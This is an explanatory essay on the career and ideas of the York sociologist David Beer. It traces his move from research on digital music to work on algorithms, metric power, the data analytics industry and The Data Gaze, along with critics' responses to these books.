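# The career and work of David Beer, sociologist of culture, data and algorithms

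## Who is David Beer, and how did he become a professor at York?

David Beer is Professor of Sociology at the University of York in England. He writes about how culture and everyday life change when software collects data about people and acts on it, for example by suggesting songs on a streaming service or scoring rental applicants for a letting agent. In 2009 he published one of the early sociological articles on the power of algorithms. His books since then include *Metric Power* (2016), *The Data Gaze* (2018) and *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* (2023).

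Anyone who reads social research on algorithms will come across David Beer's name fairly soon. He started early, and he coins short terms, such as "metric power" and "the data gaze", that other researchers can apply to their own cases. He also edited *The Social Power of Algorithms*, a 2017 journal issue that became a book in 2018, with chapters by other researchers on Facebook, Google search and smart cities. Harrison Smith, who interviewed Beer for the journal *Media Theory* (*Data Quirks and Impressions*, 2020), wrote in his introduction that researchers on digital media and society consider Beer's work essential reading. Interviewers tend to be generous to their guests, but five journals have also appointed Beer to their editorial boards, and a £10 million research centre has chosen him to lead one of its themes.

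In computing, an algorithm is any finite set of instructions for getting from an input to an output, such as a procedure for alphabetizing a list of names. Beer uses the word more narrowly. The publisher Routledge, describing his edited book, defines algorithms as "the decision-making parts of code". In this sense, an algorithm is the part of the code that sorts, ranks, recommends or predicts, rather than storing files or drawing windows on a screen. A music-streaming service, for example, holds millions of tracks and a log of what each listener has played, and its algorithm uses the log to choose a few dozen tracks to show each listener. Listeners rarely see that step, but it determines much of what they hear. The narrow sense suits a sociologist because it focuses on where software affects how people are treated, what they know and whom they meet.

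Beer came to this subject from the sociology of culture, which studies how people make, sell, share and classify such things as music, television and books, and how their tastes relate to class, age, money and technology. It does not usually judge the quality of the works. When the BBC ended its weekly chart show *Top of the Pops* in 2006, after 42 years, Beer (2006) asked in *The Pop-Pickers Have Picked Decentralised Media* how people were finding music instead. He took the show's end as one sign of a wider move from broadcasting to sites such as MySpace. He still placed himself in this field in 2012, when his author note in Sociological Research Online, *David Beer*, listed his subjects as popular culture, new media and sound. The note does not mention algorithms, although he had published an article on their power three years earlier.

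### Education and first posts

Beer took his first degree, in Sociology with Social Psychology, at the University of Bradford, then went to York for an MA in the sociology of contemporary culture and a PhD. By 2004 he was a doctoral student in York's sociology department, working on the digitalisation of contemporary music, according to *David Beer and Nicholas Gane*, an author note in Sociological Research Online. The note accompanies an interview Beer conducted with Gane, a social theorist then at Brunel University.

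While studying for his doctorate, Beer also did research on music technology and performance at York St John College, a separate institution in the same city, and helped to teach in its School of Arts, according to the author note in his *Introduction* of July 2005. The *Introduction* opened a special issue of *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet. Beer edited the issue himself, choosing papers on music from the journal's first ten years and sorting them into four groups.

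He completed the thesis in June 2006 under the supervision of the York sociologist Barry Sandywell. In *Wired for sound*, Beer (2006) argued that digital music technology mixes with older equipment and habits and does not simply replace them. In the acknowledgements he thanked Gane and Roger Burrows, a professor in the department, and within two years he had published with both.

Where Beer worked in the first half of 2007 is not entirely clear. That year he and Burrows wrote *Sociology and, of and in Web 2.0* (Beer and Burrows, 2007), an article on what were then called Web 2.0 sites, whose users make the content, such as wikis and social networking sites. They submitted it on 14 May, and it came out on 30 September. The byline lists two affiliations, the University of York and York St John University (the former college). Burrows was at York, so the York St John affiliation should be Beer's.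 Yet the article refers to "our own institution" as one place, with nearly 10,000 students on Facebook, 268 of them with profiles connected to sociology. It also mentions the institution at which they "were based at the time of writing".

The ESRC e-Society Research Programme's staff list, *Contacts*, lists Beer as "Social and Cultural Theory Translational Fellow" in York's sociology department and Burrows as the programme's coordinator. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) is Britain's largest funder of research on social and economic questions. The University of York's *A force for democracy* (2007) reports that the e-Society programme spent £6.5 million on studying how digital technologies affect society, and that the York department ran it. A colleague of Beer's held a matching fellowship for "Policy and Practice". The two titles suggest that each fellow had to convey the programme's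 findings to a particular audience, in Beer's case social and cultural theorists.

The list has no date, but it fits the article well. Beer and Burrows used figures they had gathered in March 2007, so they were writing that spring, most likely both at York. By the time the article appeared, Beer had probably moved to York St John, which would explain the byline and the past tense of "were based". Shortly afterwards AFCEA, an American association for military communications professionals, reported on the article for its members. AFCEA's *Sociologists Examine Web 2.0 101* describes Beer as senior lecturer and head of the Programme for Communication at York St John University. The exact dates of the fellowship are a guess, and the two jobs may have overlapped, as he had divided his week between the two institutions as a student.

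### From lecturer to professor

In 2008 Beer returned to the University of York as a lecturer, and has worked there ever since. British universities have traditionally had four main academic ranks: lecturer, usually the first permanent post; senior lecturer; reader, for people with an established reputation in research; and professor, a senior title that many academics never reach. Beer's move from senior lecturer to lecturer was probably not a step down in practice, because newer universities such as York St John commonly give the title of senior lecturer to staff whom an older university would call lecturers.

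Author notes in his publications give rough dates for his later promotions. He was a senior lecturer by 2012 and still held that rank on 24 September 2014, when his department's blog announced an interview about his short book *Punk Sociology* in a post headed *Dave Beer Interview*. His web page of collected journalism, *Dr Dave Beer Short Open Access Publications*, runs to August 2015. The "Dr" in its title shows that he was not yet a professor, but he could have held the rank of either senior lecturer or reader.

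The author note to *The Social Power of Algorithms* (2018) lists Beer as a reader. It also lists *Metric Power*, so it dates from about 2016 or later, and he therefore became a reader between late 2014 and 2018. The bookseller World of Books, in *Books by David Beer*, reproduces a note that lists him as a professor and gives his newest book as *Georg Simmel's Concluding Thoughts* (2019), on the German sociologist. The note omits *The Quirks of Digital Culture*, also published in 2019, so the note was probably written before that book appeared. Beer therefore became a professor between about 2016 and 2019, and went from lecturer to professor in eleven years at most.

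His description of his own subject changed over the same period. In 2012 he described it as popular culture, new media and sound. According to his University of York staff profile, *Professor David Beer*, his recent work centres on the politics of data and metrics, with a second interest in the history and future of social thought. He published *Metric Power* and *The Data Gaze* during the years in which he became reader and then professor. York has not given its reasons for promoting him, but those two books were his most substantial new work at the time.

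### Editorial work, teaching and supervision

Beer sits on the editorial boards of five journals. Board members advise the editors, often review submissions, and add to a journal's reputation. *Theory, Culture & Society* and *Cultural Sociology* are in the field he trained in, while *Information, Communication & Society*, *Big Data & Society* and *Dialogues on Digital Society* publish social research on digital technology. He was on the first four boards by 2020, when Smith and Beer listed them, and joined *Dialogues on Digital Society* more recently.

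He writes for some of these journals as well as advising them. *Information, Communication & Society* helped to organise the conference on Web 2.0 that York's sociologists held in September 2007, and ten years later it published the special issue that became *The Social Power of Algorithms*. White Rose Research Online, an archive that York shares with the universities of Leeds and Sheffield, lists 17 of his articles from 2014 to 2025 under *Items where authors include "Beer, David Gareth"*. Five of them appeared in *Information, Communication & Society* and two in *Big Data & Society*. The archive doesn't hold all his work, so these counts are only a rough guide to where he prefers to publish.

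Beer interviewed other scholars six times for the website of *Theory, Culture & Society* between April 2014 and January 2015, on subjects ranging from biometrics to the aesthetics of algorithms. He was also writing for general readers. His page of short pieces has 30 entries from December 2011 to August 2015, in outlets such as *The Conversation*, *openDemocracy* and *Times Higher Education*, on topics including pop charts, football statistics, the Apple Watch, school inspection and sociology itself. He now writes a newsletter on technology, media and culture.

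At York, Beer teaches and researches culture, media, politics and society. He also supervises doctoral students, and one of them, Benjamin Jacobsen, finished a PhD in 2020 under Beer and his York colleague Daryl Martin. Jacobsen studied what happens to memory when algorithms choose which parts of the past people see again. The thesis title, *"You Have a New Memory"*, resembles the notifications that phones and social media apps send when they bring back old photographs. In 2021, Beer and Jacobsen published a book together, *Social Media and the Automatic Production of Memory*, and an article on nostalgia and metrics.

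Jacobsen next worked at Durham University, on a project about ethics and machine learning led by the geographer Louise Amoore. In machine learning, software derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. He returned to York as a lecturer in 2023. Jacobsen reports in *Benjamin Jacobsen* that he now leads a five-year European project on synthetic data, artificial data that developers use to train AI systems.

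### The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life

Amoore also directs the research centre in which Beer now has a leading role. The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life is based at Durham and studies how people live with algorithms, machine learning and AI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research, funds the centre. According to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta to lead research cluster in £10 million Leverhulme Centre* (2025), the trust announced on 9 April 2025 that the centre was one of three winners of that year's competition for new research centres, each of which could receive up to £10 million over ten years. The centre officially launched in October 2025.

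Amoore is Professor of Political Geography at Durham and has written widely on borders, security and the ethics of machine learning. Her centre works with the universities of York, Edinburgh and Amsterdam, and with Duke University in North Carolina. According to Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms on society* (2025), each university leads a team on one large theme, and an exchange programme lets research fellows move between them. Edinburgh's theme is "decisions", which includes how armies combine human judgement with a machine's output when choosing targets.

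Beer leads York's side of the collaboration and convenes its Data cluster, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *David Beer*. The centre also describes him as "a world-leading authority" on how technological change reshapes culture and society. It has reason to praise the people it appoints, but the role suits him because he had already written three books on how data about people circulate.

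The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *Human Life in the Age of Algorithms* uses "algorithmic life" to mean a new way of knowing the world and acting in it, one that develops as people's prospects come to depend on patterns that algorithms have learned from data. Its examples include decisions on welfare and immigration and judgements about healthcare. The centre aims to bring together researchers from the humanities, social sciences and sciences to study how people wish to live with such systems. Its funding runs for ten years, so Beer's work on the Data cluster could last into the mid-2030s.

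## How did research on digital music lead him to algorithms?

Beer's interest in data about people grew out of research on how they stored and played songs. He began his doctoral research around early 2003, when few people in Britain owned an MP3 player. He then worked with colleagues at York who were already studying how software classifies people. By 2009 he was writing about the power of software that logged what people listened to and suggested what to play next.

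### The thesis on digital music

In *Wired for sound*, Beer set out to find the defining features of "the digitalisation of music and music culture". He took the distinction between digitisation and digitalisation from his 2004 interview with Nicholas Gane. Digitisation is the technical step of turning sound into code, while digitalisation also covers what people do with the results, such as taking a whole record collection on the train.

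In the spring of 2004, about a year into the research, Beer asked a lecture hall of around eighty students whether any of them owned or had used an iPod or another MP3 player, and none had. He had to wait for people to buy these devices, although advertisers gave the impression that everyone had them. He called his project a "sociology of the not-yet-there". He collected adverts, newspaper articles and buyers' guides first and did his interviews later. He interviewed three music technicians, one of them by email, and a founder of a series of club nights. He also put a short list of questions to MP3 users on two York campuses, and photographed other people with their players. This is a small body of evidence, and Beer acknowledged that it mostly reflected central York.

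Beer drew on the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler, who held that media "determine our situation" and that researchers should study the machines before asking what people make of them. Beer thought this left out too much of everyday life. He proposed replacing "determine" with "afford", a term from the psychologist James Gibson. An object's affordances are the actions it makes possible, within the limits set by its material form. An MP3 player lets its owner carry hundreds of albums but doesn't determine whether the owner plays them alone or at a party. Beer kept Kittler's interest in how machines work inside. He also kept a point that Gane had drawn from Kittler's work, that media technologies contain structures of power that their users cannot control. He did little with that point in 2006, but it is close to what he argued about algorithms in 2009.

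He tested the approach on three parts of musical life. In recording, he compared professional studios with home software that shows a picture of a mixing desk on screen, and found that musicians moved between the two. One technician told him that unlimited options didn't make people more creative, and that ideas came from working around the limits of the equipment.

Beer argued that MP3 players had turned music collections from objects on shelves into files, and had moved them out of the home into public places. One of his examples was noWax, a series of club nights that began in London in July 2003, where anyone who brought an MP3 player could be a DJ. He interviewed its founder. He also described the iPod's plain design as a "veneer of simplicity" over complicated equipment.

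Beer's thesis chapter on downloading came closest to his later work on algorithms. Record companies were fighting file-sharing with lawsuits and encryption, which scrambles a file so that only people with the right key can play it. Beer argued that encryption separates the people a file is intended for from those it shuts out, often because they can't pay. Code was thus controlling access to culture. The word "algorithm" appears in the chapter, in a dictionary definition of encryption that Beer quotes, but it isn't among the thesis's eleven keywords. The example dated quickly, since Apple removed copy restrictions from the songs in its online store in 2009. Streaming services have since brought back control of access in another form, because subscribers lose their collections when they stop paying.

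### From a library of songs to a record of the listener

Beer concluded that digital music had three main features. The first, miniaturisation, covers both shrinking devices and the compression of the music itself. The RCA synthesizer of 1955 filled a room, but by the time Beer was writing, a home computer could run a synthesizer as software. The second, non-linearity, means people no longer have to go through a recording in order. A producer can edit one part of a song without changing the rest, and a listener can shuffle tracks from hundreds of albums. The third, cultural archiving, is the storage of music in large libraries that people search using menus and databases.

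Of the three, archiving mattered most for what he did next. Beer pointed out that users of a file-sharing network search a common library far bigger than anyone's own collection. He asked who builds such archives, who catalogues them and who can get in. These questions could also apply to a record library, but music software kept a running count of the tracks its owner played most. Beer suggested that sociologists could use such counts to study taste, and in a footnote he thanked his colleague Roger Burrows for the idea. The music library had become a source of data about the listener, which Beer in 2006 saw chiefly as an opportunity for researchers.

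He came closer to the question of power in the closing chapter, where he described new television systems that monitored what viewers watched, learned their tastes and picked programmes for them. Some added an occasional programme from a related genre to prevent boredom. Beer thought music devices were very likely to develop in the same way and take decisions away from their users. He drew on the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who had written of machines becoming lively while people became inert.

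The forecast was right. IET's *Book interview computing taste by Nick Seaver*, a piece about an anthropologist's study of music recommendation, calls algorithms the cornerstone of how services such as Spotify and Apple Music recommend songs. But the forecast was not very daring, because Last.fm, a music website based in London, was already using records of its members' listening to recommend songs to them when Beer submitted the thesis. Beer did see that such recommendations mattered sooner than most sociologists.

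### Sandywell, Gane and Burrows

Beer wrote in his thesis that his supervisions with Barry Sandywell had taught him to see music technologies as products of their social context and not simply as objects. He also used Sandywell's notion of "cyberpanics", waves of public alarm about the internet, in the chapter on downloading.

Gane helped him understand Kittler and broadened his knowledge of social theory. In 2008 the two published *New Media: The Key Concepts*, a short book organised around six ideas: network, information, interface, archive, interactivity and simulation. Interfaces and archives had both been central to Beer's thesis, so the book let him apply the vocabulary of his music research to digital media in general.

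Burrows worked in York's Social Informatics Research Unit, which studied the social side of information technology, and had been writing about software that sorts neighbourhoods. Marketing companies, for example, classify households by postcode to decide what to offer them. In his thesis, Beer repeated Burrows's prediction that sociologists would soon have to study a tension between people who use software to sort themselves and software that assigns them an identity whether they choose it or not. Beer added that MP3 players and mobile phones were sorting devices too, which connected his subject to Burrows's. The following year they wrote an article together.

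### Web 2.0

Burrows had also warned Beer that any study of digital technology would be out of date before it was finished. Beer and Burrows opened their 2007 article on Web 2.0, the user-made websites of the time, by saying that the things it described might already be ordinary by the time anyone read it. MySpace had grown rapidly during 2006, but before the end of that year newspapers were reporting that teenagers considered it "so last year".

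Beer and Burrows took from Gane the idea that sociologists could either speed up and make more use of technology themselves, or slow down and perhaps urge society to do the same. They leaned towards speeding up. They wanted the new sites carefully described before anyone tried to fit them into a larger theory because, they argued, sociologists did not yet know who was using them or how. Their own descriptions were brief, as they admitted, but some are well chosen. One was of the Wikipedia entry on Harvey Sacks, the founder of conversation analysis, whose editing history showed scholars arguing over his ideas line by line, which readers of a printed encyclopaedia would not have seen.

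In the article, Beer and Burrows proposed three subjects for sociologists to research. The first was what happens to the difference between producing and consuming when a site's users also supply its content. They argued that the user's profile had become the commodity, because profiles were what drew other people in. The second was the private information people were putting in public, and they were struck by how much of it there was. The third was the talk of "democratisation" about the new sites, most of which were commercial businesses.

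Beer and Burrows illustrated this last subject with an example from their own profession. Students on Facebook were forming groups to mock their lecturers, and an American site, RateMyProfessors, had collected more than 6.75 million ratings of over a million academics, including scores for sexual attractiveness. Students could now make their opinions public, but a lecturer who found such a page had little chance to reply. Beer and Burrows thought it was too early to tell whether Web 2.0 was democratic on balance.

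Only a small part of the article leads towards algorithms, and its text describes the process without ever using the word "algorithm". Beer and Burrows cited the sociologist Scott Lash, who had written that in the new media "the data find you". Websites now mine data about their users to show them purchases and news without waiting for a search. Beer and Burrows also described the search form on MySpace, which let anyone pick out members by age, income, religion, body type or distance from a postcode. They saw in it a general "culture of sort", in which people supplied the information that others would use to sort them.

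Beer and Burrows correctly expected user-made content to become part of the mainstream and social media companies to build their businesses on profiles. They were also certain that social media users valued privacy differently from other citizens, but the anger in 2018 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, suggests that many people had not understood what they were giving away. They hoped that researchers would use social networking sites as open archives of everyday life, and many did so for about a decade, until the companies began to restrict access to their data.

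They also recommended that sociologists join the sites they studied, make "friends" there and observe from the inside. Beer followed this advice in *Making Friends with Jarvis Cocker* (2008), an article on the singer's presence on social networking sites. So music was still his main source of examples when he began studying the software itself.

### "Power through the algorithm?"

In 2009 Beer made the idea of data that find people the main subject of *Power through the algorithm?*, an article in the journal *New Media & Society*. The question mark fits, as Beer was proposing a line of research that he had not yet carried out.

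Beer started from the popular claim that the participatory web gave power to ordinary people. *Time* magazine had made "You" its Person of the Year for 2006, in honour of everyone who was adding videos and encyclopaedia entries to the internet. Beer objected that the claim covers only what users do. When they post, rate and listen, they also leave records, which software uses to decide what they will see next. People can be freer than ever to publish and still have little influence over what the software shows them.

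Beer used the geographer Nigel Thrift's term "technological unconscious" to explain why people overlooked it. Thrift meant the software, codes and addresses that keep everyday life running unnoticed. For example, shoppers rarely think about barcodes unless one fails to scan. Beer applied the idea to the web, where the software that arranges a page is much less noticeable than the page itself. He had already predicted in his thesis that digital technologies would become so routine that people would stop seeing them.

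Beer relied on Lash to argue that hidden software was also powerful. Many sociologists had explained power through hegemony, in which a dominant group keeps its position largely by winning other people's consent to its ideas. Lash argued that power was starting to work less through persuasion and more from inside the things people use. Social scientists already recognized rules that create an activity, like the rules of chess, and rules that restrain one, like speed limits. Lash added algorithmic rules, which generate new results and which most people never see. He described them as "pathways through which capitalist power works", a phrase that *Special Issue Introduction*, the opening essay of a later journal issue on algorithms, quotes alongside Beer's article.

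Beer's clearest case was Last.fm, which logged each track that a member played and recommended music by comparing the log with those of other members. *The lessons of music culture for scholarly communication* (2013), a post on the sociologist Mark Carrigan's website, describes how such systems combine listeners' profiles with the tags that people attach to songs, so that music "finds" its audience. The recommendations affect what members hear and, over the years, perhaps what they like. Beer counted this as a form of power even though no person was exercising it over another. *Special Issue Introduction* quotes him as saying that algorithms can "shape social and cultural formations and impact directly on individual lives".

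He therefore asked researchers to look beyond what people posted and study how the software worked and how its sorting affected their lives. This was good advice but hard to follow, because companies rarely let outsiders examine their systems.

The argument has a weakness that Beer himself had found in Kittler. A sociologist who describes the machine but leaves out the people who use it can only assume that the machine has power. One example from a music site cannot show how often listeners follow its recommendations or whether their tastes change as a result. It is also unclear who is responsible for the outcome. Lash's phrase points to the companies that profit, while Beer's emphasis on software making the choices can obscure their role. I think the article is best read as a reason to investigate these questions, and its readers have mostly used it that way. It still has readers outside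 specialist research, too. The sociologists Hsu and Everuss devoted an episode of their teaching podcast to it, titled *David Beer's Power through the Algorithm*.

Three years later Beer applied the argument to his own profession. In *Leave the thinking to us*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Beer (2012) imagined an app that would learn what a researcher reads and recommend what to read next. He wrote that software already did this for music, films and books, and that most academics had probably bought a book because Amazon suggested it and then used it in a lecture or an article. Haraway's idea of inert humans and lively machines appears again here, applied to academic reading. Google Scholar had begun recommending new papers to researchers that same month, so Beer was again only slightly ahead of events, if at all.

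Beer used "algorithm" very loosely in that piece. His examples include Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages, but also statistics packages and even PowerPoint, which he thought nudged lecturers towards certain ways of teaching. PageRank is an algorithm in the narrower sense of code that makes decisions, but PowerPoint fits that description poorly. A claim about the power of algorithms is harder to test when it covers nearly all software. He complained that academics who studied algorithms in finance and the military paid little attention to the ones in their own offices.

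### Popular culture as a source of data

Beer and Burrows kept writing together during these years. In 2010 they introduced an issue of the *Journal of Consumer Culture* on "prosumption", which means producing and consuming at the same time. Prosumption had been the first of their three research subjects in 2007. They published their fullest statement, *Popular Culture, Digital Archives and the New Social Life of Data*, in *Theory, Culture & Society* in 2013.

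In 2007 Burrows and the sociologist Mike Savage had argued that sociology faced a crisis, because companies now held better data on the population than sociologists could gather with surveys and interviews. That debate was mainly about data from transactions, such as purchases and phone calls. In the 2013 article Beer and Burrows turned to the data that people produce while enjoying themselves, by playing songs, reviewing films or declaring themselves fans of a band. These data come back to people as charts, recommendations and lists of what is popular, and so become part of the culture they record. Beer gave this process a much larger place in *Popular Culture and New Media*, his book of the same year.

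Beer and Burrows did not say in print who contributed what, but the references in their 2007 article give some indication. They cited Burrows's earlier work with other colleagues when they discussed the sorting of places and people, and Burrows and Savage when they called for more description. For musicians on MySpace, they cited Beer. Lash's ideas probably came from both men, since Beer had already used Lash's work throughout his thesis. Most likely, Burrows supplied much of the argument about data and classification, while Beer supplied the cultural material and the attention to how people used it. But Beer wrote the 2009 article on algorithms by himself.

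## What do his books on culture, metrics and data analytics argue?

Between 2013 and 2018 Beer published three books about what happens to data after someone has collected them. *Popular Culture and New Media* (2013) is about how data change culture, *Metric Power* (2016) is about how data help govern people, and *The Data Gaze* (2018) is about the analysts and software that turn data into decisions. In the interview he recorded with Smith in December 2019, Beer called them a "loose trilogy", borrowing the phrase from William J. Mitchell, who wrote about digital technology and cities. He had not planned a series, and he thought the connection might not be obvious to anyone else.

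### How data flow back into culture

In *Popular Culture and New Media*, Beer argued that nobody can understand contemporary culture without a way of studying data circulation, his term for the movement of data back into the lives and tastes they describe. For example, a streaming service may use a record of the songs a listener skips to choose what to play next.

Two years later, on the blog of the journal *Big Data & Society*, Beer (2015) listed what he had asked researchers to examine in the book: the devices that generate data, the archives where data accumulate, the algorithms that filter and sort them, and the ways people play with data and build them into bodily routines. Much of the book combined his earlier work, since he had already written about archives in his thesis and about algorithms in 2009.

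In 2007 he and Burrows hoped that other sociologists would treat social networking sites as open archives of everyday life, but in the book he warned them to understand the data better before using them to study society. The warning makes sense if data circulate back into the culture they record. For example, a music service's chart of its most-played songs partly reflects what the service recommended, so a sociologist who reads it as a record of taste may be measuring the recommendations.

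It is harder to judge how much data change culture, and doing so requires cases. After finishing the book, Beer looked for cases and noticed that he was collecting many from football.

### Metric power and the sideways pass

Beer, who once worked in a call centre, uses call centres as an example early in *Metric Power*. Managers can listen to calls, track what staff do on their computers and time their breaks. Employees who know this tend to comply without being told. Beer calls this kind of government by numbers metric power. He divides it into measurement, the circulation of the results, and the possibilities that the results open or close.

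In *Introducing Metric Power*, Beer connects metric power with neoliberalism, roughly the view that market-style competition is the best way to run schools, hospitals and people's own careers as well as businesses. Competition requires some kind of score, so a government that wants universities to compete for students, for example, has to publish information students can use to compare them. Beer therefore argues that competition spreads into new parts of life through metrics.

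His 2015 article on football statistics, published in *Big Data & Society* while he was writing the book, is the easiest way to see how the parts fit together. Companies such as Opta and Prozone sell match data to clubs, journalists and fans, and many top teams have their own analysts. One common statistic is the pass completion rate, the share of a player's passes that reach a teammate. A cautious midfielder who completes 45 of 50 short sideways passes has a rate of 90%. A more adventurous one who completes 27 of 30 easy passes and 8 of 20 difficult forward ones has a rate of 70%. The adventurous player may have set up two goals, but the completion rate doesn't include them, so this measurement makes the cautious way of playing look better.

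The rate matters little until it circulates beyond an analyst's spreadsheet, with commentators quoting it, fans arguing about it on radio phone-ins and clubs using it to compare players. Beer adds in the book that methods of measuring also circulate, as when a technique for rating players moves from one club to another.

Beer uses "possibility" to describe how circulating numbers affect what people can do. When Arsenal signed the defender Gabriel Paulista in 2015, the manager, Arsène Wenger, said that statistics had played a role. A player with poor figures may never get such a chance. Beer's chapter on possibility covers how metrics affect inequality, what counts as worthwhile, what is visible or hidden, and the futures people imagine.

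In a post for an LSE politics blog, Beer argued that the real power of a measure lies in people's expectation of it. Players, for example, know that others will judge them by their statistics, so they may begin to choose the safe pass over the risky one. Each safe pass then enters the next set of statistics, and the process starts again. Beer called such statistics "productive measures" because they help to produce the behaviour they record.

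Beer's argument depends on players changing how they play, but his evidence for this is thin. In the post, he mentions a suggestion that players are adapting their game and a recently retired player's remark that others had become obsessed with such statistics. Short passing could also have spread because it won matches. Barcelona won the Champions League with it in 2009 and 2011. A fair test would compare players at clubs that reward high completion rates with players at clubs that don't. Wenger defended statistics only where they supported the coach's own "eye", so even at Arsenal not every decision was based on statistics.

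Beer's cycling is a clearer case, though it involves only one person. He installed an app that tracked his ride to work and immediately began taking longer routes to increase his total distance. He also rode as fast as he could on a stretch where the app compared him with other local cyclists. He soon deleted it, partly because of these changes and partly because it was mapping his life. The story supports his claim that measures change behaviour, but it also shows that much depends on whether people can opt out, since call-centre staff cannot delete their manager's software.

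Beer thought most measurement was closer to measurement in a call centre. School inspectors in England place failing schools in "special measures", which brings targets and extra checks. In *When special measures become ordinary*, published by openDemocracy, he contrasted such occasional threats with everyday measurement, which is powerful because it never stops. In a 2016 article, he added that neoliberalism works by using metrics to make people uncertain and anxious. That is a large claim, since metrics can also reassure people. A runner may enjoy seeing a time improve, and a clear target may be less worrying than a manager's unexplained opinion.

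### The firms that sell analysis

Football also drew Beer's attention to the companies that interpret data. In *The growing power of the data analytics industry* (Discover Society, 2015), he observed that organisations often have data created for no particular purpose and then look for ways to use them. He uses "data analytics" to mean turning such data into findings, charts and forecasts that inform decisions. He thought social theorists had written about data and their effects but had neglected this stage in between.

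To learn how the industry presents itself, Beer read the marketing material on the websites of 34 analytics companies between 25 November and 2 December 2015. In *Envisioning the power of data analytics*, Beer (2018) explains that he took most of the companies from two magazine lists of big data firms to watch. He added six more from a Google search because he reasoned that a customer would probably start there. He noted the services on offer, their scale, and the hopes the companies attached to them, and found six prominent promises.

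| Promise | What the companies offered | An example of their wording |
|---|---|---|
| Speedy | Insights as events happen | "Break the speed limit at your desk" |
| Accessible | Analysis by anyone, anywhere, with little training | "self-service" |
| Revealing | Hidden value in data the customer already has | "gold mine" |
| Panoramic | A view of the whole organisation and its competitors | "360-degree view" |
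| Prophetic | Forecasts of what customers will do | "predictive intelligence" |
| Smart | Software that learns and does the hard thinking | "self-learning" |

Beer calls this set of promises the data imaginary, and it includes fears as well as hopes. In a summary for LSE, he wrote that the data analytics industry plays on the worry of falling behind in a fast world, then offers analytics as the solution. Speed was the most prominent promise, and Beer (2017) wrote a separate article about it, *The data analytics industry and the promises of real-time knowing*.

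The promises help the industry to extend what Beer calls "data frontiers", the limits of what organisations analyse. A company can do this by bringing analytics to an area that had none, such as a school or a family's fitness routine, or by persuading existing customers to analyse more.

In the interview with Smith, Beer said that promises of perfect information and perfect decisions work like a horizon, which people walk towards and never reach. They can therefore have power even though they will never be met. Suppose a retailer buys software after the seller promises it will predict what each customer wants. To use it, the retailer has to collect more data, teach staff to read the charts and give forecasts more weight in meetings, whether or not the forecasts are any good. If they disappoint, the seller can blame gaps in the data, and the obvious remedy is to collect more.

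A business can also gain from looking data-driven, regardless of what its analytics achieve. Beer applied this point to politics in *Data led politics*, an LSE piece on Cambridge Analytica. A campaign that hires such a company appears rational and well informed, and the company can present itself as a new kind of expert.

The article on the 34 companies shows well how the industry talked in 2015, but it can't show how much the talk mattered to buyers. Beer concedes that the marketing will not always match what organisations do with data, yet he writes that without the vision there would be no analytics in use. The companies' websites don't establish that. A company might buy analytics because a competitor had saved money with it, or because it came with the accounting software. Interviews with buyers, including some who decided against buying, would have tested the claim better. The sample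 also favours companies that are good at publicity, since Beer found them through magazines and Google.

Two early chapters of *The Data Gaze* take their titles from Beer's articles on the 34 companies, using the main title of one and the subtitle of the other. Beer likes building books this way. In *Academic Writing as Music*, an episode of the radio show Lost in the Stacks, he compared journal articles to singles, some of which later appear on an album. The book was out by early December 2018, when its series editor announced it in Progressive Geographies' *David Beer, The Data Gaze* (2018), although Beer and others usually date it 2019.

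The title of *The Data Gaze* adapts an idea from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *The Birth of the Clinic*, Foucault described how doctors learned to look at patients with a professional gaze, in a building that made such observation possible. Ignas Kalpokas, a political theorist who reviewed the book for LSE, explains that Beer applies this idea to data, with software platforms in place of the clinic. Analysts clean up messy data and search them without a fixed aim, as a doctor might examine a patient to find out what is wrong. Employers also use their systems to monitor the analysts, who are therefore subject to the gaze too.

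The comparison is useful because it directs attention to training and equipment as well as data. It is limited because a scoring system's mistakes may never come to light. A patient who fails to recover can show that the doctor was wrong, but an applicant whom the system rejects for a loan never gets the chance to repay it.

### Evidence and resistance

Kalpokas highly recommended *The Data Gaze* and praised Beer for writing readably and without undue drama about a subject that other followers of Foucault often make hard to understand. He did not ask whether customers believed what they read on the 34 websites.

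Thomas Christie Williams, a clinical lecturer in genetics at Edinburgh, was more sceptical of *Metric Power*. In *Book Review*, Williams (2017) describes growing "more and more irritated" at how little data there was in a book about data, then wondering whether this was part of the point. Beer argues that people in a culture full of numbers come to distrust anything without them, and Williams recognised himself in the description. He was too generous, because an argument that treats the request for evidence as a symptom of that culture can excuse any lack of it. Evidence need not be numerical, and a detailed account of one hospital or warehouse would have helped.

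Williams asked for case studies to go with Beer's memories of the call centre and reflections on how universities measure academics. His own review contains an example that would make a good one. American courts were using software to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the news organisation ProPublica had found its predictions right 61% of the time. ProPublica also found that black defendants received higher scores than others in similar circumstances. The scores were originally meant for planning support after prison, but courts had begun to use them to guide the length of sentences. The example fits the sequence Beer describes, in which a measurement is moved to a new setting and changes someone's future, and readers can check the consequences.

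His other complaint was about agency. He wanted to know who was driving the spread of metrics, which individuals gained from it, and why so many people handed over their data willingly. He thought Beer touched on these questions but did not pursue them, and that readers could hardly resist something they couldn't identify. Helen Kennedy, a Sheffield researcher on data mining, was kinder in her endorsement of Beer's *Metric Power* (2016), which she said reflects on how people live with, feel and resist the power of metrics. Endorsements rarely contain criticism, but the two judgements are compatible in any case, since a book can discuss resistance without showing much of it.

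In *Why don’t we just… stop measuring ourselves all the time?*, a column for the magazine *Big Issue North*, Beer (2017) accepted that people cannot easily escape some measures but said they could downplay, subvert or challenge them. He urged readers to make some decisions that go against the numbers and to defend their own judgement. This is easier for a professor choosing what to write than for a call-centre worker with a target. To resist effectively, many workers would probably have to act collectively, through a union or a change in the law.

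By December 2019 he sounded less hopeful. Smith asked whether people would resist data analytics as they became more aware of it. Beer replied that they might, but that analytics was already so deep in everyday life that it would be difficult to remove. He also said that its promises attracted people, himself included, even when they saw the problems. He liked having a better Spotify playlist, for example. He thought the promises would be even harder to change than the equipment.

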